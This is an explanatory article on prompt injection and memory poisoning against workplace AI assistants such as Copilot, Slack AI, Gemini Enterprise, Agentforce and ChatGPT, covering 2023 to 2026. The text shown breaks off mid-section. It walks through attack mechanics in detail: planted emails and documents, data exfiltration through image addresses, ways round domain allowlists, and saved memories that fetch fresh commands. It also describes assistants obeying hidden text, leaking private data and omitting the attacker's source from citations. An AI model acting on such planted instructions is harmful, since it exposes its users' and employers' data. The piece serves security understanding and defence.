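# Memory poisoning and prompt injection in workplace AI assistants, 2023 to 2025

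## What does a workplace AI assistant remember, and what is memory poisoning?

A workplace AI assistant is software that connects a large language model, a program that generates text, to the user's mail, files, calendar and chat. Microsoft 365 Copilot is one example. Many companies also give their staff ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a coding assistant. From 2023 to 2025, security researchers repeatedly took over such assistants without access to the victim's computer or password. They put instructions in an email, shared document, chat message or web page that the assistant would read, and the assistant followed them. Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content the assistant reads for its user.

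From 2024, vendors also gave their assistants long-term memory, so a prompt injection in one conversation could affect later ones. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or hostile instructions in the information an assistant stores and later relies on.

### How an assistant builds a reply

A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. For each reply, the software around it has to supply everything relevant as text in the context window, which is all the text available to the model at that point.

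According to Microsoft's technical documentation, when a user types a request in an application such as Word, Copilot searches the company data that the user may open, adds what it finds to the request, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. The model writes an answer, and Copilot shows it to the user and stores the exchange. Microsoft calls the search step grounding. The more general term is retrieval, which means finding relevant text and copying it into the model's context window. Microsoft's support pages say this text can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and attachments. The user's permissions prevent one employee from using Copilot to read another's files, but they don't block hostile text in the user's own mailbox, which anyone who knows the address can send.

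Many assistants can also act through tool calls, which are actions the model triggers in other software, such as searching mail or saving a memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, gives reading emails and managing calendars as typical uses. The result of each call is added to the context window as text, and the model may make another call based on it.

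The model also receives a system prompt and saved memories, neither of which the user has to type. The system prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions. A saved memory is a note the assistant keeps about a user or task and loads into later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its system prompt and found the saved memories inside it, each with a date. He reported this in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

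A user who asks what a supplier said about a delivery date types only the question, perhaps ten words, but the model may receive several thousand: the assistant vendor's rules, descriptions of the tools, some notes about the user, four or five emails, and the question.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers solved. Web forms that passed a customer's name to a database once let attackers type database commands into the name field, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers learned to send the command and the name separately, so that the database can never run the name as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model processes instructions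 and data alike as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that text as part of its instructions.

Vendors use tags that the user never sees to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool text the least authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how models represent those tags internally. It trained classifiers to read from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a passage, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers couldn't rely on wording. When an entire conversation was then wrapped in the tag for user text, passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning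 still registered as reasoning at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%, so style had overridden the tag. That test used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the paper reports the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time where they found the most.

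This would explain why labelling helps but doesn't solve the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but create no hard security boundary.

Models ignore most injected instructions, but attacks succeed often enough to be useful to an attacker who can send email at almost no cost. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), which includes older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, reports a higher average, with attacks succeeding in 19.6% of attacked runs when a model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed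 checks did. The two studies are hard to compare because the competition counted an attack only if it also concealed itself from the user.

In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company added in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that con artists use on people. A filter that looks for telltale commands is of limited use against a message that reads like ordinary office correspondence.

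### What the assistant stores

Five kinds of stored text can return to the context window. They differ in who can write to them and what it takes to remove them.

Chat history is the record of what the user typed and what the assistant answered. Some assistants also use it in later conversations. In spring 2025, Rehberger found that ChatGPT's system prompt listed about 40 of his recent conversations, with all of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The prompt also contained a profile of his habits and interests, which he could not view or edit in the settings. He relied on ChatGPT's own printout of the prompt, which can contain made-up details, though he checked it against a second account.

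Searchable company content is everything the assistant can retrieve from mailboxes, shared drives, chat channels and calendar entries. The assistant does not manage this material, and outsiders add to it whenever they email the company.

Saved memories are much shorter, and the assistant writes them itself, sometimes without being asked. Microsoft tells users that Copilot infers details from chats, such as the user's job or recurring tasks, and saves them as memories that it uses as context for its replies. They are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, the feature is on by default, administrators cannot restrict what kind of information it saves, and a company's schedule for deleting old chats does not apply to it. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives users the same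 warning. Anyone cleaning up after an attack therefore has to find both the conversation in which the malicious text arrived and any memory saved from it.

Automatic session summaries exist because long tasks overflow the context window. When the window fills up or the session ends, the model condenses what has happened and the software stores the result, a process engineers call compaction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompts governing compaction typically do not ask the model to keep trusted sources apart from untrusted ones. As a result, a claim from a web page can enter the summary with the same status as a request from the user. Ordinary chat assistants are also moving toward automatic summaries. OpenAI's newer version of memory continually updates a broad summary, while the older one kept a list of separate items.

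Coding assistants also use rules files, which are plain text files, usually in the project's folder, that hold standing instructions such as which tests to run. The assistant loads these files when a session starts, so anyone who can edit them can change its instructions. Coding assistants may keep memories as well. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written for OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recounts how Cisco's researchers found that a routine developer workflow could turn into a lasting injection in Anthropic's Claude Code.

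Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory. A message may tell the agent to save something. A standing instruction in the system prompt may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The text may be saved during compaction, or the agent may write up a finished task as a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the model selects what to keep, so a false statement that looks useful can be saved even if no message tells the agent to save it.

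Yang and colleagues write the whole cycle as two operations. Before session $t$ the memory system takes the user's request $x_t$ and fetches

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it and $\rho$ is whatever search the system uses. The software joins $c_t$ to the request. After the session it updates the memory:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including the results of tool calls, and $U$ covers any extracting, merging or rewriting. If the assistant opened an email, the sender's words are among the inputs to $U$.

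### From planting to effect

In an invented example, Priya runs the office of an engineering firm and asks her assistant to summarise a brochure that a caterer has emailed her. The last page includes a claim, in pale text, that her firm has approved this caterer as its preferred supplier. The assistant writes a fair summary and, in the same turn, saves a note that the firm prefers this caterer. Priya deletes the email. Six weeks later, in a new conversation, she asks for suggestions for the summer party. The note loads with her request, and the assistant ranks this caterer first. It gives company policy as the reason, so Priya has no cause to connect the recommendation to the brochure.

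Without memory, the brochure could have affected only one summary. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that obeys a planted email may leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the instruction as a preference may forward every later invoice. Microsoft notes that without memory to exploit, an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt. With memory, one successful write is enough if it meets three conditions listed by Dash and colleagues. The agent must save something, the saved content must be what the attacker wanted, and the entry must come back in a later session and affect what the agent does. The entry can lie dormant until then, which is why Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call their version of the attack sleeper memory poisoning.

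Now suppose the assistant saved nothing and Priya left the email in her inbox. A search for caterers could still bring up the planted text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this retrieval-dependent persistence. The planted text stays in a mailbox, file or channel and affects the assistant only when a search finds it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the assistant's own memory, and the software loads it without a matching search. The saved note about the caterer would be in the context window even when Priya asked about parking permits.

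Brodt and colleagues hold that text in memory is certain to come back, while text in a mailbox comes back only with some probability. Their claim fits a product that loads its full list of memories every time, as ChatGPT did in Rehberger's test. It fits less well when the memory system runs a search, which Yang and colleagues denote by $\rho$. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response. The distinction still helps victims clean up, because it shows them where to look. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, also separates the two. In MITRE D3FEND, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers saved memories and, separately, messages that persist within one chat thread, while *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker leaves where a tool will fetch it.

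Memory poisoning changes data stored outside the model, typically in what MITRE D3FEND's *Memory* describes as a user-specific database. Deleting the poisoned entry fixes the problem, provided someone knows it is there. Memory poisoning is easily confused with training-data poisoning, which changes the model itself for everyone who uses it and may require retraining to fix.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its training or its vendor's rules forbid. The person doing it is often the user, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Brodt and colleagues note that people use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and that one attack can involve both, since planted text may have to get past a model's refusal. Often it doesn't have to, because the planted instruction, such as to save a note about a caterer, breaks no rule.

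### Four grades of evidence

Published reports of these attacks differ greatly in what they establish, and it helps to sort them into four grades:

- A researcher's demonstration: someone made the attack work, usually on their own account and with text they had planted themselves.
- A flaw the vendor acknowledged: the maker confirmed the report, for instance by fixing the product or by issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.
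- An attempt observed in the wild: somebody other than a researcher aimed the attack at real users.
- Confirmed harm: an identifiable person or organisation lost data, money or something else of value, and evidence ties the loss to the attack.

A case need not go through these in order. Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email over 60 days, each meant to make an assistant remember the company favourably. These were real-world attempts that did not rely on a particular software flaw. Microsoft counted the links and says their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the count does not show how many memories changed.

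MITRE uses its own scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. Visitors to the ATLAS site can now filter by this rating, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The scale rates techniques, whereas the four grades rate individual cases. One real use is enough to make a technique "realized", even if every other known example comes from a laboratory, and the scale has no separate level for harm. MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks has a stricter entry requirement, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* rules out lab-only proofs of concept.

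Public reports use the word "incident" for all four grades, so the word doesn't show which grade a case belongs to. OWASP (2025) introduced its list of risks for AI agents as a response to incidents and gave as one example EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Copilot. The 36 "incidents" that Brodt and colleagues analyse include academic studies.

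## How were workplace assistants attacked through mail, messages and shared files?

### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Early work on prompt injection mostly looked at people attacking a chatbot they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is the victim, and named them indirect prompt injection. They argued that a model that retrieves outside text and acts on it is in effect running a stranger's program.

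Researchers tested hidden instructions on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put the instructions in pages on their own computer, opened the pages and started chatting. In one session, a researcher played a journalist. Bing Chat asked him friendly questions about his work until he gave his name, then pressed him to follow a link whose address contained his name in scrambled form. The hidden text set only the goal, and the model came up with the questions. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but the same sort of text worked when it came from a page.

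To test attacks through email and memory, the researchers built their own chat application on OpenAI's models. Its tools returned prepared content, so no real mailbox was at risk. One planted email made the assistant look through the user's address book and forward the email to the people in it, much as a computer worm spreads.

The researchers also gave the same application a simple store for notes to imitate long-term memory. In the first session, planted text made the model save part of the attack as a note. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. It then retrieved the instruction and began talking like a pirate. The payload was a joke and the system was a mock-up, but the experiment already included a write to memory, a dormant period and a later effect. It also mixed the two kinds of persistence,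 since the text was stored in the assistant's own memory but came back only when the user asked for it. Brodt and colleagues mark this paper as showing no persistence and say that none of the 2023 cases showed any. That is fair for the attacks on Bing Chat, but it leaves out the notes experiment.

An attacker who controls an assistant's answer still has to get the private data out of the chat. Nearly every later case used a method that also dates from 2023. A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, such as the search terms sent to a search engine, and whoever runs the site can read the full address of every request in the server's logs. If planted text makes an assistant write a link to the attacker's site with private data at the end of the address, one click sends the data to the attacker. An image doesn't need the click, because the browser fetches images automatically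 to display them. Chat assistants could produce both links and images because they format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and pictures.

Roman Samoilenko showed in spring 2023 that an image could leak a ChatGPT conversation this way, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). Samoilenko's version tricked users into pasting the hostile text into the chat. OpenAI began mitigating the problem in December 2023.

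In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Johann Rehberger described an attack that didn't require the user to paste anything. A comment or advertisement on a web page could take over the chatbot when a user opened the page and started talking to it. Rehberger wrote the planted text to take effect after two turns of conversation. Bing Chat then wrote an image address containing a short summary of the page and the chat, along with a secret he had placed further down the page, and the browser sent it all to his server. He reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that a fix was in place.

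As far as Rehberger could tell, at least part of the fix was a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to limit the domains from which a page can load content. Bing Chat could now show images only from a few of Microsoft's own domains. The chatbot could still read and follow hostile text, but it could no longer leak data by loading an image from an attacker's domain. Microsoft went on to use the same kind of list in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

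### Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024

By 2024, companies were buying assistants that searched their internal messages and files. One was Slack AI, which answers employees' questions about messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to access another member's private messages.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* shows how an attacker could steal an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, from a private channel that only one developer could open. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted one message there. Slack AI searched all public channels, including those the user had never joined, so when the developer asked for the key, the search put both the developer's private message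 and the attacker's message into the context window. Slack AI followed the instructions in the attacker's message and replied with what looked like a loading error and a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, and clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

The attacker didn't need to know the key or see the private channel. The developer couldn't easily trace the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private message as its source and left out the attacker's message. In a second demonstration, which used a similar message to show a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message, so the omission seems to have been due to chance.

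Willison (2024) pointed out in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the attack could expose anything the user could see in Slack, not just the API key used as an example. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which limited the threat to employees, guests and people with stolen logins. That limit may have ended on 14 August 2024, when Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files, because an employee could then upload an outside document containing the attacker's text. PromptArmor had finished testing by then and called this route highly likely, but did not demonstrate it. Its timeline lists no fix and ends on 19 August, when Slack judged the evidence insufficient.

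Microsoft 365 Copilot reads email, so anyone with the victim's address could be an attacker. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, published in August 2024, Rehberger planted instructions in an email and, in another version, in a shared document. The instructions took effect when the user asked Copilot about that item, for example by asking for its main points.

Rehberger was surprised that the planted text could then make Copilot search the mailbox for other messages without asking the user. In the Slack case, the attacker could get only what the victim's own question had brought up, but here an email on any subject could make Copilot fetch a different email that the attacker wanted. His demonstrations extracted sales figures and the one-time codes that Slack sends to confirm a login.

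Rehberger used a link because Microsoft had already fixed the image-loading flaw in Bing Chat. Copilot wrote the stolen text into the link's address in special characters that computers process but screens don't show. The user saw a short, ordinary-looking link, and clicking it sent the hidden text to the linked site. He also noted that an attacker could write instructions that took effect only for one particular person, so the email would do nothing in anyone else's mailbox.

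He sent Microsoft the first part of the attack in January 2024 and a complete version in February. By July the attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying such links. Microsoft didn't answer his question about what it had changed. Willison describes the same kind of repair at Amazon in January 2024. After a researcher found that Amazon Q for Business could leak chat history through a link, Amazon stopped the assistant from producing links at all. Both repairs had a drawback for users, because links to sources are much of what makes a search assistant useful.

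### EchoLeak, 2025

EchoLeak, which became public on 11 June 2025, combined the outside email of the 2024 Copilot case with the image of the Bing Chat case. It needed no click, and the user didn't have to open the email or mention it. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its head, Itay Ravia, gave the full account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). In outline, the attack ran like this:

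1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming content, but this email read like office guidance for its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search finds it and copies it into the context window with the other results.
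3. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the context window, and adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites before showing an answer. The filter covered the common way of writing a link in Markdown and missed a rarer one. At this stage the attack would have worked if the employee had clicked.
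5. Ravia's team replaced the link with an image, so that the browser would make the request on its own. The browser refused, because Microsoft's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains.
6. Some services on those approved domains would fetch any other address on request. The team found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Microsoft Teams, had no such condition. The browser asked Teams for the picture, Teams asked the attacker's server, and the stolen text arrived in the server's log.

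The email also gave the assistant a pretext for not citing it as a source. An employee would have seen an answer with at most a broken image and no sign that an outside email was involved.

Accounts differ slightly on what the attack could reach. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the email could make Copilot open internal files. Ravia describes a narrower theft of whatever was already in the context window, including the whole chat so far, the names of the user and the company, and everything Copilot had fetched from mail, Teams chats and company files to answer the question. By that account, an employee who asked about parental leave would have exposed less than one who asked about a pending acquisition. Ravia's account is the better guide because Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack.

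"Zero-click" here means that the victim did nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant, so someone who never asked Copilot anything was safe. Ravia called EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI application, because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or file, or strictly limited what could leak. Rehberger's image attack on Bing Chat also needed no click, but the user had to open the page. Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak a longer version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, and an example of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. He also saw no need for Ravia's new term, "LLM scope violation", for an untrusted email that makes a model use trusted data. Willison is right about the mechanism, but EchoLeak got past four separate safeguards: the classifier, the link filter,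 the list of approved domains and the citation of sources.

Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5, or "high". Both scores reflect the same ease of attack, but the lower one is based on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component and that the attacker can't alter any data.

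Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and reportedly gave companies options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. Aim's statements conflict on whether such an option existed before the fix. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email.

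Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft said it had no evidence of exploitation, and Aim reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Under the four grades, EchoLeak is a flaw the vendor acknowledged, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as prompt injection being "weaponized". Aim Labs had a working attack on a live product and reported it before publishing.

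### ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, 2025

The next two cases, both from the security company Noma Security, showed that the problem wasn't limited to Microsoft. The first, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, a system for building AI agents on top of Salesforce, where many companies keep customer and sales records. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4.

An attacker could reach Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, through a contact form on a company's website. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each form submission into a "lead", a record of a possible customer, so anyone could write to the company's database without an account or an employee's email address. According to Information Security Buzz, the attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent answered the question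 and also carried out the instructions. In the demonstration, it collected the email addresses of the company's other leads.

The attack sent the data out in the address of an image. A list of approved domains should again have blocked this, but one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and the researchers registered it (Willison, 2025). Brodt and colleagues put the price at five dollars. The browser then treated the researchers' server as part of Salesforce.

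By 8 September, Salesforce had taken back the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Customers were also advised to check their existing leads for unusual submissions. The repair did not remove stored text, so any instructions planted before September would still be in the database, where an agent could read them.

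GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and in Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says an attacker could plant instructions in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email. In Noma's example, an attacker shares a document about budgets with the company without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets, the search retrieves the document and the assistant follows the instructions in it, even though nobody has opened the file.

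Those instructions could make the assistant search everything it had permission to read for words such as "confidential" or "salary". A company chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise may use, and every later question can draw on all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* lists Gmail, Calendar and Docs among those sources. The assistant put what it found into the address of an image, and the employee's browser requested the image. The employee still got the budget figures, so nothing looked wrong.

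GeminiJack sent data out automatically, as EchoLeak had, and its planted text could start new searches, as in the 2024 Copilot attack, which widened its reach. Noma published the attack on 8 December 2025, and Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that the description was accurate. According to news reports, Noma first notified Google in either May or June, so the repair took about half a year.

Google changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise work with their search and indexing systems, rather than only blocking the route by which data left. It also separated the two products so that they no longer share the same model-driven processes. SC Media reports that Google has not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot judge whether a planted document can still influence an answer.

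### Why a planted email behaves like a memory

None of the assistants in these company products saved a memory. The attacker's text stayed in the mailbox, channel or database instead. Brodt and colleagues still class all five attacks, from Slack AI to GeminiJack, as having retrieval-dependent persistence.

This makes the attacker's work easier. In the memory cycle of the previous section, hostile text could enter only if the model chose to save it. With company content, the text $c_t$ that the search $\rho$ fetches for a request $x_t$ comes from a store $D_t$ that other people fill:

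$$c_t = \rho(D_t, x_t).$$

The attacker writes to $D_t$ by sending an email or filling in a form, which the mail server or database then saves. Planted mail has to influence the model only once, when the model reads it, whereas poisoning a saved memory requires influencing the model both when it writes the note and when it later acts on it.

The attacker's difficulty is getting the search to pick the right email out of thousands. Many search systems turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system does the same with the question and returns the passages that score highest on a measure such as

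$$\operatorname{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ that of the passage. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. An email on one subject is close to only a few possible questions. Systems often cut long texts into chunks and give each its own embedding, however, so one long email about many subjects can be close to many questions.

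Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering from search results. The EchoLeak email covered subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's search works, so Ravia's team had to guess that it used embeddings. The email came up for questions on various topics, but the team gives no figure for how often.

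Even a low rate can be enough, because the email stays where it is. If planted text comes up in a fraction $p$ of an employee's questions, and the questions are independent of each other, the chance that it comes up at least once in $n$ questions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ were 2%, an invented value, the cumulative chance would be about 64% after 50 questions and about 98% after 200. The attacker doesn't have to send anything more or know when the employee will ask. This narrows the gap that Brodt and colleagues see between the two kinds of persistence. The gap is large for a single question but may nearly disappear over several months of daily use.

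A user can see a planted email and delete it. Once it is gone from the store, the assistant can't retrieve it again, although an answer it influenced may survive in the chat history. A saved memory can outlast the email that caused it, but it usually affects only one person. A shared document or a message in a public channel can reach every colleague whose search finds it. In the GeminiJack example, any employee who asked about budgets would have triggered the same document.

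### SearchLeak, 2026

Flaws that let outsiders extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot kept appearing after EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one from October 2025 that also scored 9.3 and needed no action by the user. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records another from March 2026 that scored 7.1 and needed some user action. Both entries describe the flaw as a form of command injection, list an official fix and report no exploitation. Neither entry explains how the attacker's text got in, so these flaws can't be counted as further cases of planted mail.

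On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The page accepted a question as part of its web address, and Copilot treated that question as instructions. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link and send it by email or chat, without planting anything in the company's files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so security software that checks for suspicious addresses was unlikely to block it. One click opened the page and made Copilot search the victim's mailbox.

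From there the attack resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put an email's title, which might contain a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image. Varonis got past the list of approved domains by using Bing's image search, which would fetch a picture from any address it received. The attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

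Microsoft patched the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, though its numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database, as reported in The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). SearchLeak is less dangerous than EchoLeak because it requires a click. Its instructions came in the link, so it doesn't show whether a planted email would still have worked in June 2026. But a year after EchoLeak, attackers could still send data out through an image request to an approved Microsoft domain. Bing's domain was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, and Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat had also left image requests to it allowed.

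## How were false memories planted in ChatGPT and Gemini?

Attacks on saved memories began with general-purpose assistants, mainly ChatGPT, which people also use at work. OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. On 5 September it extended memory to its company plans, Team and Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In the announcement's workplace examples, ChatGPT could remember the tone an employee prefers in blog posts, a developer's programming language, or the charts a manager wants in a monthly business review. The owner of an Enterprise account can switch memory off for the whole organisation.

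Staff can now write to ChatGPT in Slack or Microsoft Teams, where it can use whatever information and tools an administrator has connected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). People also get seven days to prepare for a required move from a personal ChatGPT workspace to their employer's, according to the same notes, so some staff evidently had personal accounts first. The workspace owner's memory switch applies only to the company's workspace.

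### False memories in ChatGPT, May 2024

ChatGPT saves a memory through a tool call, and in 2024 a user could trigger that call by asking it to remember something. In the Embrace The Red post *ChatGPT*, Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could also trigger it, using a shared document, an image and a web page.

Rehberger easily planted false memories in ChatGPT through a document and an image. ChatGPT had just gained the ability to open files from a user's Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive. When Rehberger referred to a Google Doc in a conversation, ChatGPT saved every bullet point of the planted text as a separate memory, then used those memories in a new chat. It also saved memories when he asked it to analyse an uploaded image that contained instructions. A single injection could add dozens of false memories or delete all the real ones.

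Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but did not call the memory tool. Two other phrasings of the request worked some of the time, which ruled out his first suspicion, a fixed control such as software that disables tools once outside text has entered the chat. The protection seemed to depend on a language model's judgement, so an attacker could keep rewording the request until it worked.

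The danger in these tests was that ChatGPT would keep basing its answers on false facts or an attacker's preferences. No data left the chat. An attentive user could have noticed a false memory, since ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" above its reply and users could click to see what it had saved. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, and he then investigated what else could be stored in a memory.

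### SpAIware, September 2024

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT send all later conversations to his server. He gave OpenAI a working demonstration in June 2024 and published it on 20 September.

The attack sent the data out in the address of an image, a method researchers had used against ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023. OpenAI had responded in December 2023 with a check called url_safe, which determines whether the ChatGPT app may display a given link or image. The check worked only if the app called it, and at first only the web version did. The iPhone app didn't, and neither did the macOS and Android apps when OpenAI released them in 2024.

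Rehberger's demonstration used ChatGPT's macOS app. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, and hidden instructions on the page made it save a memory. In every later conversation, that memory led ChatGPT to add an image, which could be invisible, with the user's words and ChatGPT's answers in the image's web address. The planted text stopped working in July, but Rehberger soon found a version that worked.

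Earlier image attacks could leak a conversation only while the hostile text was in the context window. With SpAIware, ChatGPT had to read the hostile page only once for later chats to leak too. If an employee used ChatGPT on Monday to compare hotels and one of the hotel pages contained the attack, a draft contract pasted into a new chat on Thursday would also have gone to the attacker.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app in September, the same month that memory reached company accounts. The fix stopped ChatGPT from sending a conversation out by loading an image from any server the attacker chose. Rehberger later wrote that the fix also covered the iPhone app, but he did not mention Android.

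Rehberger said a website or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever memories an attacker wanted. The url_safe check also let some information through, as he and another researcher had already shown. Because OpenAI's fix was to the app, a hostile memory saved before the update would presumably still load afterwards, even if it could no longer leak data through an image. Rehberger advised users to go through their saved memories and delete any they didn't recognise.

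### Memories that fetched new commands, October 2024

The SpAIware memory could do only what Rehberger had written into it. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, he described a memory that made ChatGPT fetch further instructions. He reported it to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented it at the Black Hat Europe security conference.

The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to read a particular discussion page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. Text on the page made ChatGPT save a standing order to open the next page in a numbered series at the start of each new conversation and follow the commands there. A counter, also kept in memory, tracked which page came next. The first command changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture of the user based on everything it had stored, which by then included the false facts that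 the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

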